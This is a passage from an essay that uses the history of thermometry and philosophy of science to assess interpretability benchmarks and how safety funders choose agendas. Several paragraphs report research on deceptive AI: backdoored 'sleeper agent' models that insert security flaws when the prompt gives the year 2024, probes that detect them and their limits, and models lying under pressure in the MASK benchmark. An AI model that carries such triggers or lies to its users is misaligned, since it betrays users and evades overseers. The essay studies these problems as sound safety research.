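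Under this scheme, the requirements for a claim depend on how people use it, and that use can change after publication. The curve detectors began as an exploratory finding about a few neurons in one image model. If a funder cites them as a reason to spend millions on reverse-engineering language models, the claim needs stronger support than it did in 2020. The original researchers may have moved on to other work by then, so it would make sense for the funder to pay for the missing controls.

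## How a field builds its first measures

A funder who pays for missing controls learns whether one claim holds up. To compare many methods, the funder would want a score, and somebody has to check that the score measures the right thing. Suppose a group scores dictionaries by how well they recover a language model's features. Checking that score would require knowing the model's real features, but the group knows about those only through dictionaries and similar tools.

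Physicists had the same problem with temperature. A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this means plotting mercury's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. A good theory of heat might tell us how mercury expands, but nobody could test such a theory without measuring temperatures. In *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an episode of The HPS Podcast, the philosopher and historian of science says this circle left him completely stuck. His way out became the main idea of his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

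### From sensation to thermometer

People first judged temperature by touch. Later they made thermoscopes, glass tubes without numbers in which a liquid rises as it warms. They trusted these devices because the liquid usually rose when things felt warmer. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, so people came to trust it over their hands, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with them.

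Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to investigate, then use what they learn to correct it. The new standard may contradict the old one in places, but the two must agree sufficiently overall. Chang admits, in a passage quoted in NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, that requiring "sufficient" agreement mainly expresses an intention to respect the old standard as far as is plausible.

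A thermoscope shows which of two things is warmer but not by how much. To give it a numbered scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries they tried melting butter, deep cellars, the heat of a healthy body and the hottest water a hand could bear. Water doesn't always boil at the same temperature either, though boiling water seemed a better choice. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that it boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the dissolved air out, and the water then boiled at 112.2°C.

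Instrument makers could still use the boiling point, because ordinary water contains enough air to keep it from heating well past 100°C without boiling. They could also measure the temperature of the steam, which stayed close to 100°C even when the water was hotter. But around 1880 John Aitken found that steam in dust-free air can cool below 100°C without condensing. The steam point had seemed fixed only because the air had contained dust. A standard can therefore work well for a reason nobody knows, and fail when conditions change.

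### Agreement between instruments

Even thermometers that agreed at the fixed points disagreed at temperatures in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26. De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. On his scale, where water boiled at 80 degrees, one mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury seemed best. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and this conflicted with John Dalton's theory of heat.

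In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault therefore chose air for high temperatures.

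Regnault's test assumes little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. It shows that air thermometers are consistent, but not that air expands evenly with temperature. It could also have given no clear answer, since several types of thermometer could have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none could have passed. And Regnault used mercury thermometers to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus, although his own results counted against them. This did little harm, because the tubes held very little air and mercury works well at moderate temperatures.

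Chang's example of mixing liquids shows how a bad starting point can lead to a good measurement. The vessel affects the temperature of the mixture, so it should start at the mixture's temperature, which is what we want to find out. Suppose the right answer is 70°C, and the vessel contributes a tenth of the result. If we start with the vessel at 50, the mixture comes out at 68. If we repeat the experiment with the vessel at 68, we get 69.8, and with the vessel at 69.8, we get 69.98. The error from our first guess shrinks tenfold each time. But if our thermometer reads two degrees too high, the readings will settle just as quickly on 72.

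Agreement between different methods helps with errors of that kind. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang says that the methods of Wedgwood's critics were no better established than his, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* takes from Chang's book the practical lesson of trying several ways to measure the same thing and believing the ones that agree.

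The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that inaccurate measurements can agree because they share a bias. For example, two kinds of dictionary trained with the same sparsity penalty may both split features, so their agreement is weak evidence that the split features are real. It would be stronger evidence if a method without that penalty found the same features.

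### Progress before measurement

Chang's account begins with people who already have a rough sense of hot and cold. Leverage Research, an independent research group, looked at fields where researchers started with even less. It described "early stage science" as having few established theories, poorly understood instruments, unexplained phenomena and little agreement among researchers. Flawed theories are common in such fields and are sometimes helpful.

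One example is the invention of the battery. In the 1780s Luigi Galvani made the legs of dissected frogs twitch by touching them with metal, and concluded that the frogs produced electricity. Alessandro Volta suspected that the metals produced it, but had no instrument sensitive enough to test this. He touched pairs of metals to his tongue and found that some produced the bitter taste he knew from electric charges. Galvani was wrong about the frogs, but he had found an effect that Volta could reproduce by other means.

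Early telescopes were harder to learn from. In 1643 Antonius Rheita announced new moons around Jupiter and Saturn. When other astronomers couldn't see them, he said that only his more powerful telescope could show them. In 1647 Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have an even more powerful one, finally convinced astronomers that the supposed moons were fixed stars.

In cases like these, we can recognise progress before anyone has a good measure, such as when researchers isolate an effect that others can reproduce, or use a new instrument to settle a dispute they couldn't settle with earlier ones. Better instruments also lead to better theories, which help researchers improve the instruments. When Joseph Black weighed what remained of a mineral after heating it, he found evidence that it had released a gas. Later chemists, with better equipment, used measurements of weight to replace the theories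 that had guided the earlier experiments.

But Leverage deliberately chose its cases from fields that went on to succeed. Alchemists also had strange phenomena, poor instruments and flawed theories, and Chang calls alchemy "a glorious dead end". Leverage had also described its own psychology research as early-stage, and cited the results as one reason to think such a stage exists. It therefore had an interest in showing that good science can look disorganised at first. It may be right, but a group can't show that its work is promising just by calling it early-stage.

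### Fixed points for neural networks

Early interpretability researchers labelled neurons by eye, much as people once judged temperature by touch. Automatic scores then replaced some of this work, partly because they tended to agree with people. Later, controls using random networks corrected both methods, as the thermoscope had corrected touch, by showing that people and automatic scores could find neat labels where there was little to explain.

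Researchers have also given sparse autoencoders (SAEs) something like Regnault's test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Dictionaries of about 131,000 items for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their items. If a dictionary is meant to list *the* features of a model, this is a worse failure than that of the mercury thermometers. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants a few useful items, and each dictionary might have found a different part of a longer correct list.

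Researchers can build networks whose workings they know and use them as reference points for checking a method. David Lindner and colleagues (2023) did this with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the fraction of symbols that are x, up to and including each position in a text. For the text "x a x b", it should output 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. One part of the compiled network marks every x with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. A method for finding circuits should pick out these two parts and nothing else.

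A compiled network differs a lot from a trained one. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own space in the network's activity, so the network normally has no superposition. A method that examines one neuron at a time could therefore do well on compiled networks and badly on language models, where polysemantic neurons are common.

Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench*. They trained ordinary transformers to use circuits chosen in advance. They ran the network on two inputs and copied the activity of one part of the circuit from one run into the other, then rewarded the network for giving the answer the intended program would give after the same swap. They also trained it to ignore swaps in parts outside the circuit, so that it couldn't do the computation elsewhere. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network,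 but ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for spreading a computation over many parts or keeping a backup.

Model organisms are a different kind of fixed point. Researchers train a model to have a known property, such as the hidden goal in the auditing game, so they know whether a detector should find it. They don't specify how the model should produce the property, so they don't know what the mechanism looks like. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

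Soon afterward, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe from the difference in a model's internal activity between answering "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous (*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, 2024). The probe almost perfectly separated cases where the model was about to misbehave from cases where it wasn't. This was a surprisingly good result for such a simple method, but the researchers warned that it might depend on how they had trained the models. A model that came to deceive people without anyone training it to might not represent its intentions so clearly.

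Later evidence strengthens this worry. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. The training had changed the models' activity even on the first few words of unrelated text, and amplifying this change made the models write text resembling the training data. A method could therefore succeed on a model organism by detecting leftovers from its training, much as dust made the steam point seem fixed. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the leftovers, so researchers can make better organisms and should probably repeat their earlier tests on them.

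### Two benchmarks from 2025

By 2024 interpretability researchers had many methods but few shared tests. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complained that most studies used ad hoc evaluations, which made it hard to measure progress or compare techniques. In 2025 researchers released two benchmarks that addressed this complaint in different ways.

In *SAEBench* (2025), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, covering eight designs or training methods, on eight measures. Some were the usual internal measures, such as how closely a dictionary rebuilds a model's activity with few items. Others tested whether the items were useful or cleanly separated. One test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, say, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier could be relying on either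 profession or gender. Researchers remove the dictionary items most closely tied to gender, then check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions among both men and women. In another test, they try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model without removing other knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual internal measures did not reliably bring better results on the practical ones. The nested dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues had proposed to reduce splitting and absorption did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. A developer who had looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected them. Even within a single SAE design, the best number of active items varied with the task.

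SAEBench compares SAEs mainly with each other. The other benchmark, by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025), also compares them with different kinds of method. Their *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* uses tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right name. It has two parts:

- **Finding circuits:** A method ranks the connections in a network by how much they matter for a task. The researchers keep only the highest-ranked ones, at several circuit sizes, and measure how well the network still does the task. For a network from InterpBench, they can also compare the ranking with the known circuit.
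- **Finding variables:** A method has to find where a network stores a particular quantity, such as the digit to carry in a sum. The researchers swap the activity there between two inputs and check whether the answer changes as it should.

The best methods for finding circuits estimated each connection's effect from gradients, or learned which connections to switch off. For finding variables, SAE features did no better than the network's own neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of correct swaps to find the directions that store the variable. This method had an advantage because it trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The comparison is fair if we want to know which method finds a variable that researchers have already described, but an SAE is supposed to help when they don't yet know what to look for.

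Mueller, Geiger and colleagues say their results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress. The gradient methods clearly beat weaker ones on shared tasks, which nobody could have shown as convincingly from separate papers. But the benchmark tests how well methods locate computations, so it doesn't show whether better scores help anyone detect deception or correct a model. Only SAEBench directly tested the link between internal and practical measures, and found the link unreliable.

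### What a premature benchmark can hide

A young field can also trust its measurements too early. When John Dalton proposed that elements combine in simple proportions, some of the best measurements of the time conflicted with his proposal. A benchmark built from them would have given a correct theory a low score. Later chemists improved their methods by assuming he was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought this was typical and that scientists usually accept a theory long before they have good quantitative tests of it.

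A score can also be repeatable without measuring what its name suggests. People may get the same score every time they take an anxiety questionnaire, but this doesn't show that the questionnaire measures anxiety. Psychologists therefore check whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and can be told apart from measures of something else.

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a check of that kind on AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The resulting correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if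 unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that asks about common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A more capable model gets more of these questions right because it knows more, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on honesty. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. Tests of social bias had a much weaker correlation with capability. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models have more of this knowledge and so score as less safe.

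The choice of formula can create the correlation. Suppose model A is 90 percent confident in each of its answers and gets 90 percent right, while model B is 60 percent confident and gets 60 percent right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure that is supposed to reward good calibration, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

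A: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Model A is only more accurate than the other model, though this makes it look much better calibrated. A measure of calibration error alone would give both models 0. Ren and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. Brier scores followed capability closely, while a separate measure of calibration error followed it much less.

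A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models really do give fewer dangerous wrong answers, people who use them are safer in that respect, but it would be a mistake to credit safety research for the improvement. The correlation also depends on which models we compare, and it will usually be lower among models of similar capability. The 2024 figures describe the models of that time, so judging a benchmark today requires repeating the calculation with current models.

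Later work showed that measuring something more specific can sometimes fix the problem. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy. They asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, for example by assigning it to defend a company. A model counts as honest if it repeats its own mistaken belief and as lying if it contradicts a correct one. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models that did well on older tests of truthfulness often lied under pressure. MASK still works only if the neutral questions reveal what the model believes and the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.

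### How far agreement has come

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions: whether the importance it assigns to a part matches the effect of changing that part, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its results are stable, whether its causal claims hold up, and whether people can understand its explanations.

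Researchers would first choose a model, a behaviour and a standard of success, then compare the method with baselines such as random directions and single neurons. They would repeat the analysis with different random seeds and settings and report results on all five dimensions, including those where the method does badly. For SAEs, the test of stability is whether dictionaries trained from different seeds contain matching features, which is similar to the test Regnault applied to thermometers.

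So there is agreement about what to look at, at least among the review's many contributors, who come from different universities and companies. There is much less agreement about the numbers. Barez and colleagues say that their metrics aren't the only correct ones, that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and that a method's score can depend on the task. They also expect a full evaluation to take a lot of resources, perhaps too many for large-scale studies. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

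Researchers don't fully agree about what belongs in the field either. Under the review's definition, using a probe to show that a model's activity contains certain information isn't mechanistic interpretability unless researchers also test whether the model uses that information. Google DeepMind's interpretability team would count the same probe as a success if it detected harmful requests better than any other method. A common benchmark would have to favour one of these views or report a separate score for each.

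Interpretability scores are therefore more like thermoscopes than thermometers. They may show which of two methods does better on a task, but not that a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is as large an improvement as one from 0.8 to 0.9. This matters when we average scores across tasks. In activation patching, averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can reverse the ranking of two components, and a change of scale can likewise reverse the ranking of two interpretability methods. Unless we know which scale is right, we can't use the average to decide which method is better.

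### Signs that scores can carry weight

Nobody needs to know the true features of a language model to see whether a benchmark is becoming trustworthy. Funders and researchers can watch for several things:

- **Different tests agree.** Benchmarks whose designers made different assumptions put the same methods in roughly the same order.
- **The order is stable.** It stays much the same when another laboratory repeats the tests with new random seeds and on other models.
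- **Built-in answers carry over.** Methods that do best on compiled networks and model organisms also do best on ordinary models, wherever an experiment can check them.
- **Better scores help elsewhere.** When a group improves its score, it also gets better results on a practical task that it didn't use for development.
- **Safety scores add something.** Once we know how capable a model is, its safety score still helps us predict how it will behave.
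- **The losers accept the result.** Researchers whose method does badly change the method or their plans, and seldom dispute the test itself.

Interpretability shows some of these signs. SAEs failed to beat simpler methods in several tests by different groups, and DeepMind's team changed its priorities as a result. The evidence on practical usefulness is worse, since SAEBench found that the measures developers had been using predicted it poorly. Researchers have mostly not tested whether results from networks with built-in answers carry over to ordinary models, because they seldom have an independent answer for an ordinary model.

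Researchers could test such a measure by making forecasts. Before a new model comes out, they could rank their methods using networks with known circuits, then predict which methods will plan the most successful swaps inside the new model. If the ranking is right for several models in a row, a high score will be informative even to people who disagree about what a feature is. If the ranking keeps failing, researchers will need different fixed points, as thermometer makers did after trying the melting point of butter and the temperature of cellars.

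## Choosing which agendas to fund and when to stop

Checking benchmarks against forecasts would take several generations of models, and funders have to decide before then. They also get applications to fund agendas that have no benchmark. They can try to judge an agenda's promise, meaning whether further work on it is likely to be worth the cost.

### What makes an agenda promising

Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, observed that scientists often appeal to promise when they choose what to work on, but that philosophers had said little about how to assess it. Whitt proposed that a promising idea is empirically fertile and conceptually viable, which means roughly that it keeps suggesting new things to find out and that its concepts are coherent enough to work with. Several philosophers have since tried to say how promise should be assessed. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay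 on the problem, quotes a list of seven proposals that the philosopher Jamie Shaw compiled in 2022.

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer gave a more detailed answer in 2014. They ask whether a young theory could become coherent, and they look for four signs:

- **Potential explanatory power:** the theory explains something important that its rivals explain badly or not at all, or it answers one of the field's standard questions in a new way.
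- **Potential inferential density:** its ideas connect with each other and with established knowledge.
- **Potential consistency:** researchers seem able to remove its contradictions, including those with accepted theories.
- **Programmatic character:** researchers have a plan and some tools for dealing with the problems they already know about.

In early 2025, parameter decomposition did well on this list. It offered a new definition of "feature" and connected with earlier work on superposition. Its argument about feature splitting had a gap, but the idea behind the method suggested how to fill it. A reviewer could have called the agenda promising without believing it would work on a large model.

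Šešelja and Straßer apply the same four criteria more strictly as a theory gets older. An agenda that has only potential explanations in its first year should have some actual ones by its fifth. They also argue for supporting theories that compete with accepted ones, because any accepted theory may run into a crisis, and a field that has developed no alternatives will then have nothing to turn to.

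A funder can also ask whether a paradigm is likely to lead to better ones. For example, researchers who tried to explain image models neuron by neuron found polysemantic neurons, which led them to superposition and then to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The philosopher Thomas Nickles notes that scientists knew in advance that some of their most fertile theories were false, and that some theories they presumed true led nowhere. Fertile failures are much easier to recognise afterwards, but one early sign is that an agenda fails in specific ways that other people can study. Feature splitting in SAEs was one such failure. If a group can only report that its method needs more tuning, its successors will learn little.

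### Weighing benefits against costs

A promising agenda can still take too much effort to be worth pursuing. Duerr and Fischer, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, treat the choice of what to pursue like an investment under uncertainty. They ask how valuable each possible outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much effort it would take. One project is more worth pursuing than another if it offers a higher expected gain for the same effort, or the same expected gain for less effort. Most real projects differ in both respects, so choosing between them requires judgement.

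Some projects are worthwhile whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a lot from experiments at the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. In the following invented example, projects P and Q cost the same, but if they fail, we learn something only from Q.

| Project | Chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
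| P | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |

Q is the better choice, even though its success would be worth less. Safety researchers can design more projects like Q, but they need to be able to tell why a project failed. When SAE probes lost to a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, the DeepMind researchers couldn't say whether the dictionaries were bad or the whole idea was wrong. The result would have been more useful if they had first found a way to distinguish between these explanations.

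Failed projects can also leave useful by-products, such as better measurement techniques. Ideas of similar quality can also take different amounts of resources to pursue. Duerr and Fischer focus mainly on mental effort, and they expect an idea to require less of it if it is simple, comes with a plan, or lets researchers borrow tools from elsewhere. SAEs required little mental effort to pursue because neuroscientists had already developed dictionary learning.

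Duerr and Fischer don't think a formula can combine all this. A reviewer has to decide how much simplicity, explanatory power and other virtues matter, and should then check these weights against admired examples from past science. For instance, if a reviewer's weights would have ruled out work on Copernicus's theory in 1550, the reviewer should either change them or explain why Copernicus was a lucky exception. This check is useful but one-sided if all the examples are successes, so reviewers should also test their weights on failures.

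A safety funder also has to consider risks that a philosopher of pure science can ignore, such as helping people build dangerous systems faster. Šešelja and colleagues allow for this by asking who is pursuing an idea and for which goals. A project on how models do modular addition might suit a student who wants to learn the methods but be a poor use of money meant to prevent catastrophes.

### Whether anyone can judge promise

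Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who attacked the idea of a fixed scientific method, gave reasons to doubt that any general criteria can identify promising research. Reviewers judge a new idea by what they already know, but some of the best ideas conflict with it. Galileo's physics, for example, conflicted with the accepted knowledge of his time. Shaw takes this further, arguing that the research may overturn the standards by which reviewers judged it. The right standards would then be the ones we hold afterward, so we could tell only in retrospect whether the research was worth doing.

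Interpretability has already had a case like this, when the discovery of polysemantic neurons undermined the aim of giving each neuron one label.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that we can't predict the invention of a radically new concept, because to predict it we would have to describe the concept, and then we would already have invented it.

Shaw concludes that criteria can make research more efficient in contexts where people can predict the course of science with some success. A funder therefore has to ask whether an application belongs to such a context. Reviewers know roughly what could go wrong if a group wants to run an existing decomposition method on a model ten times larger. They know much less about a proposal to replace the concept of a feature, so a low score from them is weaker evidence against it.

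*What Should We Do in Science?* adds that we can sometimes see that an experiment is worthwhile without predicting its result. Nobody knows whether fusion will become a commercial source of power, but we can estimate whether an expensive experiment is likely to answer that question. This reply is useful for projects with a clear question, but less so for a case like Galileo's, where critics disagreed with him about what would count as an answer.

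In other work, Shaw proposes distributing research money by lottery. A safety funder could first reject applications that are incompetent or dangerous, then draw lots among those that reviewers can't confidently rank. If the projects chosen by lot did as well after five years as those the reviewers had ranked highest, the funder would also learn that the rankings had added little. Funders can rarely make this comparison now, because they don't see what the rejected projects would have achieved.

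### What experts can tell a funder

Duerr and Fischer want whoever judges an idea to know the science well and be impartial. Such people are hard to find in a small field, because those who understand an agenda best are often working on it or on a rival one.

The funder Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016, when it considered supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematics of idealised agents. It asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's recent papers. The reviewers disagreed about some of the work, and their reviews left Open Philanthropy with strong reservations. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the risks of advanced AI early on.

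In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. It did so even though its advisers remained, on balance, sceptical of MIRI's research. One reason was that a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Open Philanthropy had also funded other safety groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

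A funder can reasonably increase a grant even when the average opinion of the work has hardly changed. If nine reviewers think an agenda is worthless and one has good reasons to think it could be extremely valuable, its expected value may be higher than that of an agenda all ten find mildly useful. But a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. The review of logical induction carried weight because of who wrote it, and because Open Philanthropy had previously looked for someone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research and found nobody.

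A survey asks many experts about many agendas at once. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 researchers rated technical research areas from a list of 105. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and each area's score for promise was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. The table shows some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets.

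| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Understanding the mechanisms of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |

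The area in the first row ranked first overall, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, its average importance rating would have been 4.5 and its score 19.13, tying it for fourth place. Detecting hidden abilities ranked sixth, but its score is much more reliable because 16 people rated it. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be ranked.

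The sample may also be biased. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written about the listed areas, and about a tenth took part. They sensibly asked people to rate only the areas they knew, but this means many were probably judging their own work. Nobody can check, because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong sign that funders have good opportunities, but it is weaker evidence if most respondents were recommending what they already do.

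Multiplying the two averages is also questionable, because the importance question was about solving an area's problems completely, while the tractability question was about making measurable progress in two years. An area where a full solution would be very valuable and a small step towards it is easy could score 5 on both, even if $10 million would bring that solution hardly any closer.

Evaluation and monitoring ranked well, while machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. The definition of tractability partly explains this, since theoretical work seldom shows measurable results within two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term approaches, and list important but less tractable areas separately.

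The written comments may be more useful than the ranks. One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities could also help developers create them, which would offset its safety benefits. A funder can investigate a specific worry like this, but can't learn much from a half-point difference between two areas rated by different people.

### Why a funder might support the second-best agenda

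Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't justify giving all the money to the highest-scoring agenda. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in 1990 with the example of continental drift. Most geologists rejected the theory in the 1920s and 1930s. Each may have had good reasons, but Kitcher thinks geology would have been better off if they had been more evenly divided.

Scientists don't have to disagree to work on different things, though Kitcher thought this diversity might have to come from stubborn people who keep defending inferior theories. Šešelja and colleagues distinguish what is worth pursuing for a community from what is worth pursuing for one of its members. For example, ten geologists could all have agreed that two of them should work on continental drift, and then decided which two.

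Suppose that a funder can pay ten researchers. If n of them work on an agenda, it succeeds with probability

P(1 − e^(−0.3n))

P is the chance of success with unlimited staff. Let it be 0.5 for agenda A and 0.3 for agenda B. Each additional researcher helps less than the one before. With all ten on A, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48. With six on A and four on B, A succeeds with probability 0.42 and B with probability 0.21. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

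1 − (1 − 0.42)(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.54

The split is better because the last few people on A add little. Removing the tenth person lowers A's chance by less than one percentage point, while the first person on B gives B a chance of nearly 8 percent.

The gain disappears if the agendas are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose both fail if a shared assumption is false, and that assumption holds with probability q. For a fair comparison, we keep each agenda's overall chance of success the same as before, at a = 0.42 and b = 0.21. If the remaining risks are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is a + b − ab/q.

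| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

When q is 0.5, the funder should put everyone on A, because B can succeed only in cases where A very probably succeeds anyway.

A funder should compare agendas by their assumptions rather than their names. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition are different methods, but all depend on networks being divisible into parts that are seldom needed together. Funding all three gives little protection if that assumption is false. Adding a group that tests models' behaviour from the outside, or one that works on the theory of idealised agents, would give more protection.

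Shaw argues that models of how to divide scientists between projects, including Kitcher's, unwittingly make a problematic assumption about future research. The funder in this example can't know the values of P, but the case for a split doesn't require precise values. If B's real value is only 0.1, the split gives 0.46, so the funder loses about two percentage points by guarding against being wrong about A.

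A funder sometimes has to choose between one large project that can't be divided and several small ones. Šešelja and colleagues describe a case in which the best theories are T1 and T3, with T2 slightly behind. Funding T3 would use up the whole budget, but the same budget would cover both T1 and T2. Funding T1 and T2 may be the best choice, even though T3 is better than T2.

Diversity can also protect a field from giving up too early. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they often do. Kevin Zollman (2010) used this case to illustrate his models of scientists who share results. In these models, a well-connected community can converge on the wrong theory because everyone reacts to the same evidence, which happens to be misleading.

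A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a new method works 60 percent of the time, an old one works 50 percent of the time, and five groups each test the new one ten times. Each group drops the new method if it works fewer than five times, so each has a 17 percent chance of dropping it. If the groups decide separately, all five drop it about once in 8,000 cases. If they pool their 50 tests and drop it together when it works fewer than 25 times, they all abandon the better method in about 6 percent of cases. The pooled decision is more accurate than any single group's, but when it is wrong, no group is still testing the method and able to discover the mistake.

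Safety researchers shouldn't hide results from each other, because they need to learn quickly which methods fail. A funder can still get some of the benefit of withholding results by paying one or two groups to continue with an approach that most of the field has dropped, as long as those groups know the evidence against it and have a reason to think they can overcome it.

### When to stop

Funders can support an unpopular agenda for a while without committing to fund it forever. *Theorizing as Problem Solving* (Bhardwaj et al., 2025) warns management scholars that most research directions are unlikely to be fruitful, and offers a five-phase process for deciding whether to continue with one. If safety research is similar, funders should expect to stop most of the agendas they support, and a funder who never stops any will soon have no money for new ideas.

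The simplest rule for when to stop is a time limit. DeepMind's interpretability team limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, which works because researchers can easily return to the question later. It's much harder to restart a laboratory after its staff have left. Under a time limit, a group that has just made a breakthrough also has to stop at the same point as one that has learned nothing.

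It is usually better to agree in advance on what would count as failure. A group working on parameter decomposition could say, for example, "If we double the number of available pieces in a model with a billion parameters and the number in use nearly doubles too, our method hasn't solved feature splitting." It should also say whether that result would end work on one training procedure, on all methods that decompose weights, or on the plan to explain networks piece by piece. Without such an agreement, the group can always move to a broader claim that the result doesn't refute. Lakatos's account of degenerating programmes doesn't prevent this, because it sets no deadline for abandoning one.

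How much a missed milestone tells us depends on how fast a good agenda would have moved. Suppose that we think an agenda has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and that an unsound one would never reach the milestone. If a sound one would reach it within two years 60 percent of the time, missing it lowers our estimate to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

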